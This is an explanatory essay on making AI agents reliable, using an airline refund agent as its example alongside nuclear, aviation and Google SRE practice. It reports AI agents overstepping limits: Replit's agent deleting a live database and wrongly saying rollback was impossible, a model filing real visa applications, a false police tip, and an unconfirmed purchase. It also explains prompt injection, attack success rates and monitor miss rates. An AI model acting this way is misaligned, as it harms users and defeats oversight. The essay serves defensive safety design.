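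Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The result refutes only the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Two programs that fail together once in 10,000 inputs are still better than one that fails once in 1,000, provided the system can tell when they disagree.

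Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot confirm that program versions fail independently when the required reliability is very high. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than that would take 300 million runs without a joint failure, the same number needed to show that rate for a single program.

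### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies is the closest equivalent to hiring separate teams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

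The correlation was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, as an engineer would expect. It was also higher between more accurate models, which is more worrying because those are the models an airline would want to use. This may be partly innocent, since some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and good models may choose these more often while weak models guess more randomly. But a shared wrong answer wins a vote just as easily when it is nearly right. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and if the trend has continued, today's leading models share even more of their errors.

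If the airline uses a second model to check the first, it needs to know how often the checker misses the first model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured a slightly different rate, which is how often two models agree when both are wrong.

### The beta factor

Nuclear risk analysts often estimate the effect of shared causes with a number called the beta factor, written β. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backup. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

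P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^2.

The shared causes contribute the first term, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute the second.

Suppose the airline has two copies of a model review each action before the scaffold carries it out, and each copy misses one bad action in 100. If they miss independently, both miss one in 10,000. If 30% of the misses share a cause, the probability is

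0.3 × 0.01 + (0.7 × 0.01)^2 = 0.00305,

or about one in 330, which is 30 times worse. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so the airline gains little by adding more copies:

| Arrangement | Bad actions that every copy misses |
|---|---|
| Two copies, independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two copies, β = 30% | 1 in 328 |
| Three copies, 30% of misses common to all | 1 in 333 |
| Two copies that each miss half as often, β = 30% | 1 in 661 |
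| Two copies, β = 10% | 1 in 925 |

The 30% is invented, and it may well be too low for two copies of the same model with the same prompt. The airline could measure the real figure by planting 10,000 bad actions in recorded requests and having both copies review them. Each copy would miss about 100. The airline would expect both copies to miss the same action about once if their misses were independent, and about 30 times if β were 30%. This test is far smaller than the ones for rare failures, because it needs only enough planted mistakes to count the joint misses. However, the planted mistakes may be easier to notice than the agent's real ones.

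### Making the second check different

Using a second model from a different developer is the easiest change, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it helps somewhat. But both models were probably trained on much of the same public text, and at the airline they would read the same instructions and booking record. In the earlier example of the day-first date, the second model could easily read 3 April as 4 March too.

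A checker would catch that mistake if it used different information, such as the flight schedule, where the month appears as a word. It should also read the payment record itself rather than the agent's summary, because an agent that has misunderstood a request will usually write a summary that makes its decision look right.

Ordinary code fails in different ways from any language model. A few lines in the scaffold can compare the proposed refund with what the customer paid, and no wording in the customer's message will change the comparison. Code like this can't judge whether a medical certificate justifies an exception, so the airline still needs a model or a clerk for that, and clerks have blind spots too. A rule that a programmer copies from the written policy will also contain the policy's mistakes. If the policy leaves out passengers whose flight moved by nine hours, the agent, the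 second model and the coded rule will all refuse them.

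## Limiting the damage a failing agent can do

A second model, a vote or a coded comparison lowers the chance that a bad action gets through, but some still will. Engineers therefore also use containment, which is design that keeps a fault in one part of a system from spreading or doing large damage. It can work even if nobody predicted the fault, which makes it attractive for an agent whose possible mistakes nobody can list.

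### Containment in reactors and aircraft

The nuclear industry usually describes defence in depth as five levels, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. Careful design and maintenance keep the plant in normal operation. If it drifts, control systems bring it back. If an accident starts anyway, safety systems such as emergency cooling handle the kinds of accident the designers planned for. In a worse accident, the containment building should keep the radioactive material inside, and if any gets out, the emergency services move people away. At Three Mile Island, about half the reactor core melted, but the building kept most of the radioactive material in. The levels protect less well when one event disables several of them, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

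Airliners once had a separate computer for almost every job. Newer ones run several programs on one computer to save weight and power, so without safeguards a bug in the maintenance log could disturb the flight displays. ARINC 653, an industry standard, separates the programs by giving each one a partition. A partition has its own area of memory, and the computer blocks the program from writing anywhere else. It also has fixed slots in a repeating schedule, for example 20 milliseconds in every 100, so a program stuck in an endless loop can't take time from the others. The drawback is that a program with nothing to do still keeps its slot, which leaves some capacity idle.

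Partitions don't stop a program from sending a wrong message through a permitted channel. Most of the harm the refund agent could do would happen that way, through calls to tools it is allowed to use.

In the Simplex pattern, complex software does the work, while simple software that engineers trust checks it and takes over when necessary. Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but not that a much faster one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. A short routine then checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold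 even if a person took the fast program's place.

A flight computer often can't check whether a steering command is correct, so Sha proposes that it reject only commands that might make the aircraft unstable. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, with a simpler backup based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. The sophisticated controller is supposed to stay within the range that the simpler one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), who studied under Sha, describes the result as a system with the safety of the simpler component and the features of the more sophisticated one.

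The weaker test also suits the refund agent. Code in the scaffold can't judge whether every refund is right, but it can tell whether the airline could fix a mistake afterwards. A wrong $200 refund passes this test, but cancelling 3,000 bookings doesn't. The backup can also be simpler than Boeing's, because the customer can safely wait while a doubtful request sits in a queue for a clerk. But Sha wants engineers to verify the simple component, and they can't verify a clerk, so the airline should apply the same limits to clerks' commands.

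Sha also requires that the complex software can't corrupt the simple software and that the simple software acts in time. For the airline, this means the agent must have no tool that can edit the scaffold's rules, and the scaffold must check each tool call before running it rather than in a review that night.

### Google's rules for agents that repair outages

Google now lets agents change the systems that run its services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the company's reliability engineers contain these agents. One agent, AI Operator, responds to alerts by looking for the cause and choosing a remedy, such as stopping traffic to one group of servers ("draining a cell"). It has worked on thousands of incidents and can act alone in minor ones, but an engineer has to approve critical operations.

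Google's most important rule concerns the tools, which must be "incapable of single-handedly taking down production", whoever calls them. AI Operator therefore never runs a command directly. It sends a request to a separate control program called Actus, which works roughly like this:

1. Actus gives the agent a list of available remedies and turns its choice into a concrete plan.
2. It runs the plan in a trial mode that changes nothing, confirms that the plan concerns an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions already under way.
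3. It assesses the risk under current conditions. If the risk is too high for the agent to act alone, Actus asks an engineer to approve the plan.
4. It carries out the plan and keeps checking whether it worked.

The risk check matters because an action can be harmless at one hour and cause an outage at another. Suppose five cells share the traffic and each runs at 60% of its capacity. If an agent drains one, the load on the other four rises to 75%. At a busy time, with each cell at 85%, the same action would push the other four to 106%. Conflicting actions matter too, because even at the quiet time, two agents that each drained one cell would leave the remaining three at 100%.

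Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones, or withdraws all agents' permission to act alone.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that some of Google's AI tools have shortened incidents, with automatically built dashboards shortening them by about 44%. They don't report how many harmful actions the guardrails have stopped, so their paper is weak evidence of how well the containment works, though it is good evidence of how an experienced operator designs it.

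The airline can apply the rule about tools by making its cancellation tool accept only one booking reference at a time, so that no single call can cancel thousands of bookings. When the airline does have to cancel thousands, for example because a storm has closed an airport, it needs a second tool that has its own safeguards and that the refund agent can't call.

### What the agent can reach

Google gives each agent a separate identity instead of letting it use its developer's login. The agent receives only the permissions it needs (least privilege), and only when it needs them. A developer's login usually gives access to much more than one task requires, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that a single bad prompt could then bring down servers around the world. Separate identities also let engineers see in the logs whether a person or an agent made a change.

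For the refund agent, the scaffold could create a permission at the start of each request that covers only the verified customer's bookings and expires when the request closes. If the customer mistypes her reference and enters a stranger's, the booking tool refuses to return the record, so the agent can't leak the stranger's itinerary. The drawback is that someone has to work out in advance what access each job needs. A mother who asks about her adult son's booking will have to wait for a clerk, even if she has a good reason.

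A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can work without affecting anything outside it. A coding agent in a sandbox can wreck a copy of a database and leave the real one intact. But someone eventually has to apply the agent's work to the real system, and differences between the copy and the real system may hide mistakes.

The coding platform Replit added this kind of separation after an accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out its agent during a freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It had evidently been told not to make changes but was still able to make them. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that the same command from an agent in development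 would destroy only test data.

Sandboxes can also fail because of simple setup mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains how models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment. An easy precaution is to have an ordinary program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside address before the agent starts, and not to run the agent if the program succeeds.

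### How much it can do before someone notices

A rate limit caps how often an agent can do something. A circuit breaker cuts the agent off completely when a count gets too high. Google requires both for its agents because agents can do damage much faster than a person can.

In an older example from medicine, a patient recovering from major surgery may have a pump that gives her morphine when she presses a button. Nobody can verify that she will press it sensibly, yet the pump has to be safe. Such pumps typically ignore further presses for some minutes after each dose, so pressing repeatedly can't give her another dose too soon.

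Suppose the refund agent normally cancels 400 bookings a day, or about 17 an hour. The airline sets a limit of five cancellations per request and a circuit breaker that opens at 50 in an hour (all figures are invented). An agent stuck in a loop, cancelling one booking a second, would reach the per-request limit in five seconds. That limit would not catch a slower failure, such as a bad update that makes the agent cancel one booking in every request, even when the customer only had a question. At 83 requests an hour, the breaker would open after 36 minutes, and the airline would have at most 50 cancellations to sort out.

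The breaker will also open after a storm, when far more than 50 customers an hour have good reason to cancel. The airline can raise the limit, but someone will have to choose the new limit in a hurry, on the day when the agent makes the most mistakes.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do harm. If the breaker opens after the agent has cancelled a customer's Friday seat but before it has booked her on Saturday's flight, the interruption leaves her without a seat. The scaffold should treat the two steps as a unit and either finish both or restore the Friday seat.

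### Trying first, and undoing afterwards

The trial mode in Google's second step is a dry run. Google requires every system its agents use to have one, so that the agent, the safety software and human reviewers can see what an action would affect before anything changes. If the refund agent asks to cancel a booking, a dry run might show that the booking covers four passengers, although only one has written in. The scaffold can then stop the cancellation.

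Programmers have to build and maintain a dry-run mode for every tool. If the dry run uses different code from the real action, their results may differ. The situation can also change between the two. For example, a dry run may correctly show one free seat on Saturday's flight, but someone else may buy it before the agent does. Reserving the seat for a short time would protect the agent's customer better than a dry run would.

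Another approach is to make actions reversible for a while. The scaffold could mark a booking as cancelled but keep the seat off sale for 30 minutes. If the circuit breaker opens in that time, the airline can restore the booking. With 400 cancellations a day and one seat per booking, the airline would lose 200 seat-hours of selling time a day, which it would hardly notice. Delaying refunds until the next morning would similarly give the airline time to catch a wrong payment, but customers would wait longer for their money.

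Large jobs can also be done in stages. When the airline has 3,000 bookings to cancel after a storm, it can cancel 50, check them, and then continue with larger batches. That limits the damage from a wrong list to 50 bookings, provided the check reveals the mistake.

Backups are the last resort, and they must be out of the agent's reach. If the agent's account can delete them, one bad command can remove both the data and its backups. Vanlightly recounts that Replit's agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and, fortunately, got his data back. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. After an agent fails, its operator should check the backup system itself to find out what is recoverable.

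Restoring a backup can itself do damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that when engineers make dozens of software changes in quick succession and one is bad, going back to the last good version also removes the repairs and security fixes made since. Google therefore wants the option of switching off just the faulty feature or writing a quick correction. Similarly, if the airline sells 10,000 bookings a day (another invented figure), restoring a copy from six hours ago would erase about 2,500 good ones. The airline would do better to record every change the agent makes, along with the previous value, and reverse only those changes.

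### Meeting the mass-cancellation target

The airline's third target, a mass cancellation at most once in 10 million requests, would take 41 years of traffic to test on the agent alone. A coded limit makes the test much shorter, because the airline can test the agent and the limit separately.

Suppose the airline replays 30,000 requests, about 15 days of traffic, and the agent never asks for a sixth cancellation in any of them. By the rule of three, such attempts occur at most once in 10,000 requests. If the limit fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, then the rate of mass cancellations is at most

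(1/10,000) × (1/1,000) = 1/10,000,000,

which meets the target. The calculation covers runaway cancellations within one request. The airline still needs the hourly breaker for the slower kind.

The limit is easy to test because the airline can plant as many attempts as it needs. It needs 3,000 without a failure, which a computer can run in minutes. The attempts have to differ, because ordinary code normally treats the same input the same way, so 3,000 copies of one attempt amount to a single test. Some should involve simultaneous calls, and others retries after a timeout. The airline should also test the limit with its counter switched off. If the scaffold can't count cancellations, it should refuse them all, even though a counter fault will then delay honest customers.

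Each bound has 95% confidence, so the airline can be only about 90% confident that both hold. To be 95% confident in both, it needs about 36,900 requests and 3,690 planted attempts, which is still manageable.

This multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, which would be false if one update both garbled the tool's description and removed the limit. If such an update causes one attempt in 100, the limit fails in about 1.1% of attempts, and the bound on mass cancellations rises to one in 910,000 requests, or one every 15 months. The airline wouldn't catch this with its planted attempts, because the limit was in place during that test. The airline should therefore keep the limit in separate code and never change it in the same release as the agent.

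This method doesn't help the airline meet the first target, because a wrong refund of $200 is within every limit. The airline still has to make the agent accurate enough to meet that target.

### Machines that stop and agents that carry on

Many machines fail by stopping, and engineers often design them that way. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop and the reactor shuts down. An ordinary program that can't find a file will usually report an error and end. A fault is easier to contain when it stops the process it occurs in.

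An agent may instead fail by finding another way to complete its task. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice form failed to load, so the model found the real one on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cite a State Department official who said that one arrived in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

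That seems a fair description of the harm, but the case is instructive because the original fault was just a page that didn't load. A script written for the practice form would have stopped there. The developer can't simply train the persistence out of the model, because it also helps an agent recover when a tool times out.

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal tests after finding these cases. This is effective containment, but such tests can no longer show how a model behaves on live websites. A milder measure is to allow only approved addresses, so that the agent can reach the practice site and no others. A list of blocked addresses would have helped only if someone had thought to include the State Department.

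The refund agent could fail in a similar way. If the payment tool is down, the agent might issue a travel voucher, move the customer to a more expensive flight or promise her the money by email. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail and measured how much of their accuracy the agents kept. The airline also needs to know what its agent does instead of using the failed tool, so it should switch off each tool in turn and read the record of tool calls. The problem is harder when an agent works around a deliberate barrier.

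### Where containment runs out

Google's approach works partly because the job is narrow. AI Operator chooses from a catalogue of known remedies, and its tools are written by Google, which can therefore add a dry run and a capacity check to each. A general assistant organising a family's move abroad needs a browser, an email account and a bank card. Least privilege doesn't restrict it much, because the task could require almost anything. It also has to use other people's websites, which rarely offer a dry run or a way to undo a submission. Its user could grant access one step at a time, but would then be doing much of the work.

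Some actions can't be undone. The airline can't unsend an email, and it probably won't recover money from a thief. It can put its strictest limits on these actions and leave the agent more freedom with the rest. The refund agent could look up fares and draft replies freely, and make small payments to the original card. A clerk would handle every payment to a new account.

An agent can also do harm through words alone. Stan reports that during a test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder case. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The tip was one short message sent through a public form, so no sensible rate limit would have stopped it. A dry run would have shown that the agent was about to submit a form, but not that the tip was false.

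The refund agent could cause similar trouble by telling a passenger that her flight is cancelled when it isn't. She would stay home and miss it, even though the agent had changed nothing in the booking system. The airline can reduce this risk by having code insert the flight's status from the schedule in a fixed sentence that the agent can't edit. The agent's replies would be stiffer, and it could still say something misleading in the next sentence.

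## Human approval and human takeover

Several of the airline's safeguards depend on a person. A clerk handles doubtful requests and payments to new accounts, and someone has to take over when the circuit breaker stops the agent. People fail too, so the airline needs to know how often and under what conditions. People are bad at approving proposed actions and at taking over when automation fails, for partly different reasons.

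### How nuclear analysts estimate human error

Nuclear risk assessments assign probabilities to operators' mistakes, such as failing to start backup cooling in time, just as they do to pump failures. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022) describes a method for estimating these probabilities. An action can fail in five ways: the crew may miss the signs, misunderstand them, choose the wrong response, carry out the right one badly, or coordinate poorly with other teams.

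For each of these that applies, the analyst starts with a base probability, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. She then adjusts it for up to 17 other conditions. Poor displays, weak training, interruptions, fatigue and time pressure all raise it. Separately, she estimates the chance that the crew will need more time than it has. The two combine like this:

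P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(mistake)) × (1 − P(too late)).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a clerk misjudges 2% of unusual refund requests when her screen is clear, and that a poor screen triples this to 6%. If one request in ten also needs more time than she has, she fails on about 15% of requests with the poor screen (1 − 0.94 × 0.90). Most of these failures come from the deadline, and a course on fare rules wouldn't prevent those.

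SPAR-H, an older and simpler method, has one base error rate for thinking and another for acting, and multiplies them by up to eight factors (Boring and Blackman, 2007, *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*).

Estimates of human error rates are less certain than those of pump failure rates. The NRC draws them from simulators, plant records, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors at all. The airline can get better estimates, at least for approvals, by planting bad requests and counting how many its clerks catch.

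### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can replace the watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

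Taking over is even harder than approving actions. Manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that understanding. A takeover also usually happens because something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average.

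Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running them by hand, and that the next operators would never learn those skills. The airline has the same problem. Its current clerks know the fare rules because they used to handle every request, but a clerk hired next year will see only the unusual ones.

Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, but they can teach general strategies for dealing with them. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training because they rarely have to step in.

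*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes engineers for treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. This is a fair criticism of human failure rates, which count a clerk's mistakes but not the times she notices something nobody asked her to check, so the airline should record both.

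### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit.

- **2:10:05.** The autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up.
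- **2:10:51.** The stall warning began to sound continuously, which meant that the wings were about to lose lift. He applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.
- **2:11:42.** The captain came back. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
- **2:14:28.** The recording ended.

The original fault, a wrong speed on the left-hand display, lasted only 29 seconds, and there was a written procedure for losing airspeed readings. But less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

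The displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not display a message about it to the pilots. The computers also rejected readings from the stall warning's sensors whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. It came back when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

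The two co-pilots had 2,936 and 6,547 flying hours, but neither had trained at high altitude in manual flying or the lost-airspeed procedure. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and knowing the warning was coming. BEA recommended compulsory, regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. This fits Bainbridge's argument well, although the investigators also listed the displays, poor teamwork and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents as contributing factors.

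Engineers had classified the loss of airspeed readings as "major" because they assumed pilots would keep control and quickly find the right procedure. BEA found that this assumption had not held in this accident. The FAA's table allows a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, so an analyst who lowers a hazard's severity because a person will step in is relying heavily on that person.

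### How people approve an agent's actions

Approval looks easier than takeover because the agent waits and the person only has to answer one question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has long asked users for permission before running many commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

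Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers would have added little as a second check. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

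Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automated check. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, and people may do better when they have something to lose. The check does less well on subtler cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

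If clerks caught few of the refund agent's errors, their approval would be almost worthless. The earlier allowance of one wrong decision in 20 depends on clerks catching nine in ten of those errors. If they caught 13.6%, the agent could be wrong only once in 173 requests.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study from early 2026 of how users' oversight changes with experience. Automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people still watch the agent after they stop approving each step. But the study didn't measure how many harmful actions they missed, and by Bainbridge's argument they will watch less well as the agent improves.

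An agent may also fail to ask for approval. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him to confirm the purchase as it was supposed to. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake. A request for approval is a weak safeguard if the model decides when to make it. The airline can instead have its payment tool reject any call that lacks a clerk's approval code. Such a check is harder to build for a browser agent, because software outside the model may not detect which click on a shop's website spends money.

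### Google's five levels

Google's reliability engineers use approval as a stage on the way to letting an agent act alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, each with its own condition for moving up:

| Level | Who does what | What engineers need to see first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People investigate, decide and act | |
| 1, assisted | The agent investigates and suggests; people decide and act | Tools that can investigate, and engineers who use them |
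| 2, partial | The agent acts after a person approves | Reliable proposals and a safe way to carry them out |
| 3, high | The agent acts alone in specific, well-defined situations | Sustained success on cases that experts have checked, and strong safety controls |
| 4, full | The agent handles whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones | Ability to work through several steps and change course |

The move to level 3 is the critical one, because people no longer approve each action. Google requires statistically significant success rates for this move but doesn't publish a pass mark. The evidence also depends on how carefully engineers review records of past repairs. After an incident, software suggests a record of what the engineers did to fix it, and they accept, correct or reject it. The accepted records help form the agents' test set. If engineers accept suggestions out of habit, the test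 set will contain the software's mistakes. As agents take over routine incidents, there will also be fewer human repairs to learn from.

When Google's control program sends a risky action to an engineer for approval, the agent drops from level 3 to level 2. The engineer then has to decide at the most difficult moment, which is what Bainbridge warned about.

### Should people keep practising?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. They expect AI to at least quadruple the amount of new code, and they think people who try to review every line will get tired and approve without reading. They want engineers to design guardrails, check test data, and review designs and policies instead. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission requests, which gives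 some support to this approach. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to respond first to every alert and to have a tool for paging a human when they are stuck. He points out that engineers set alarms to ignore small problems to avoid waking someone, whereas an agent could look into all of them. He is building a company on this idea.

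Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will fix many incidents, but he worries about those they can't fix and keep trying to. By the time engineers step in, the agents may have made the incident worse, and the engineers will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did. They might also have to work against agents that are still making changes. This is a forecast, though Hochstein cites Air France 447 as an example of complex automation contributing to a disaster.

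When Google's agent can't solve a problem, it passes its investigation history to an engineer. The history should help the engineer understand the system faster, if it is accurate. Google also has a "Red Button" that can stop every agent at once. But an engineer who stops all the agents then has to repair the system without them, so Google still depends on the skills it considers counterproductive to preserve.

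Tane proposes a two-week trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks at it, and the team counts how often its engineers reach a conclusion the agent missed. This is a good test of routine diagnosis, but it can't settle Hochstein's objection, because the agent has only read access and a bad incident is unlikely to happen in those two weeks.

Average repair times could also mislead. Suppose 100 incidents take engineers an hour each. With agents, 99 take half an hour and one takes 20 hours. The average falls from 60 minutes to about 42, even though the longest repair takes 20 times as long as before. Companies would also need to publish their longest repair times and how often an agent made an incident worse before a person took over.

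A drill could test the disagreement about skills more directly. A company could let agents damage a copy of its systems, then have two groups of engineers try to repair it, one that regularly repairs systems by hand and one that only designs guardrails. If both recovered it equally fast, Google's position would look much stronger. Until someone shows that, it seems unwise to stop practicing manual repair on any system that people may still have to fix.

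### Making approval worth having

The refund agent makes about 40,000 tool calls a day. If a clerk spent ten seconds approving each one, the airline would need 14 clerks working eight-hour days, and they would probably soon stop reading the calls. If clerks instead approved only payments to new accounts, and there were 40 of these a day (an invented figure), spending five minutes on each would take three hours and 20 minutes.

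The clerk needs to see the original payment, the evidence of the customer's identity and the result of a dry run, not just the agent's summary. She also needs enough time to refuse, so the scaffold should hold the payment if nobody answers a request, and the airline shouldn't judge clerks by how many requests they clear in an hour.

The airline can then measure the catch rate by planting bad requests among the real ones, using mistakes that agents or clerks have made before. It should tell the clerks about this, because Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a system when its failures are artificially increased. If the clerks miss most of the planted requests, the airline should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and cap the payments at a lower amount.

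## Attackers, and agents that work around their limits

The bad requests that the airline plants among its clerks' work imitate past mistakes, but a thief can study what the airline catches and write something new. Most reliability mathematics assumes that faults don't respond to safeguards. A bearing doesn't wear out faster because the plant has installed a spare pump, so an engineer can multiply the rate of a fault by the rate at which the safeguard fails. This assumption doesn't hold for agents, because attackers can choose what an agent reads, agents sometimes look for a way around a limit, and models may behave differently when they notice a test.

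### When someone chooses the input

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to change what the agent does. For example, an airline customer could submit a medical certificate with an instruction, in white text on the white page, to refund the fare whatever the rules say. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but the model would read it, and the model can't reliably tell the airline's instructions from anyone else's.

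The airline's ordinary failure rate is an average over its operational profile, but an attacker can send only the type of request that fails most often. If fᵢ is again the agent's failure rate on requests of type i, then

failure rate under attack = max(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ).

In the earlier example with three types of request, the agent failed on about 2% of requests on a normal day. Someone who sent only group bookings would see it fail 20% of the time. An attacker can also look for types of request that nobody listed.

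Suppose a certain phrase always makes the agent pay a refund the airline doesn't owe, and one ordinary request in a million contains that phrase. The airline would expect to pay about one such refund every 16 months. If a fraudster posts the phrase on a forum and 100 people use it the next day, the airline will pay as many of these refunds in that day as ordinary traffic would cause in 137 years.

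### How often the attacks succeed

Attackers can also keep trying. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 on attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If attempts with a 17.8% success rate had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after only ten, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others.

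Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected in public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1 came out in September and has since had a successor.

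But Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to attack better. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and repeated the test. The "probes" in the table inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, as an extra safeguard.

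| Model | Attacker | Attempts that succeed, no probes | Attempts that succeed, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Original | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Original | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5's failure rate without probes rose 34-fold because the attacker improved. A pump's failure rate does not rise for this reason. An attack's success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, and attackers can keep improving after a company finishes its tests.

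Anthropic considers the stronger test very generous to the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. This argument is good for a company's private coding agent but weaker for the refund agent, because any customer can write to it and people who find a trick can share it.

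In the stronger test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through requests that a safeguard had passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. The safeguard was meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard therefore probably made attacks more likely to succeed, and a buyer who tested only the newer model would have missed this.

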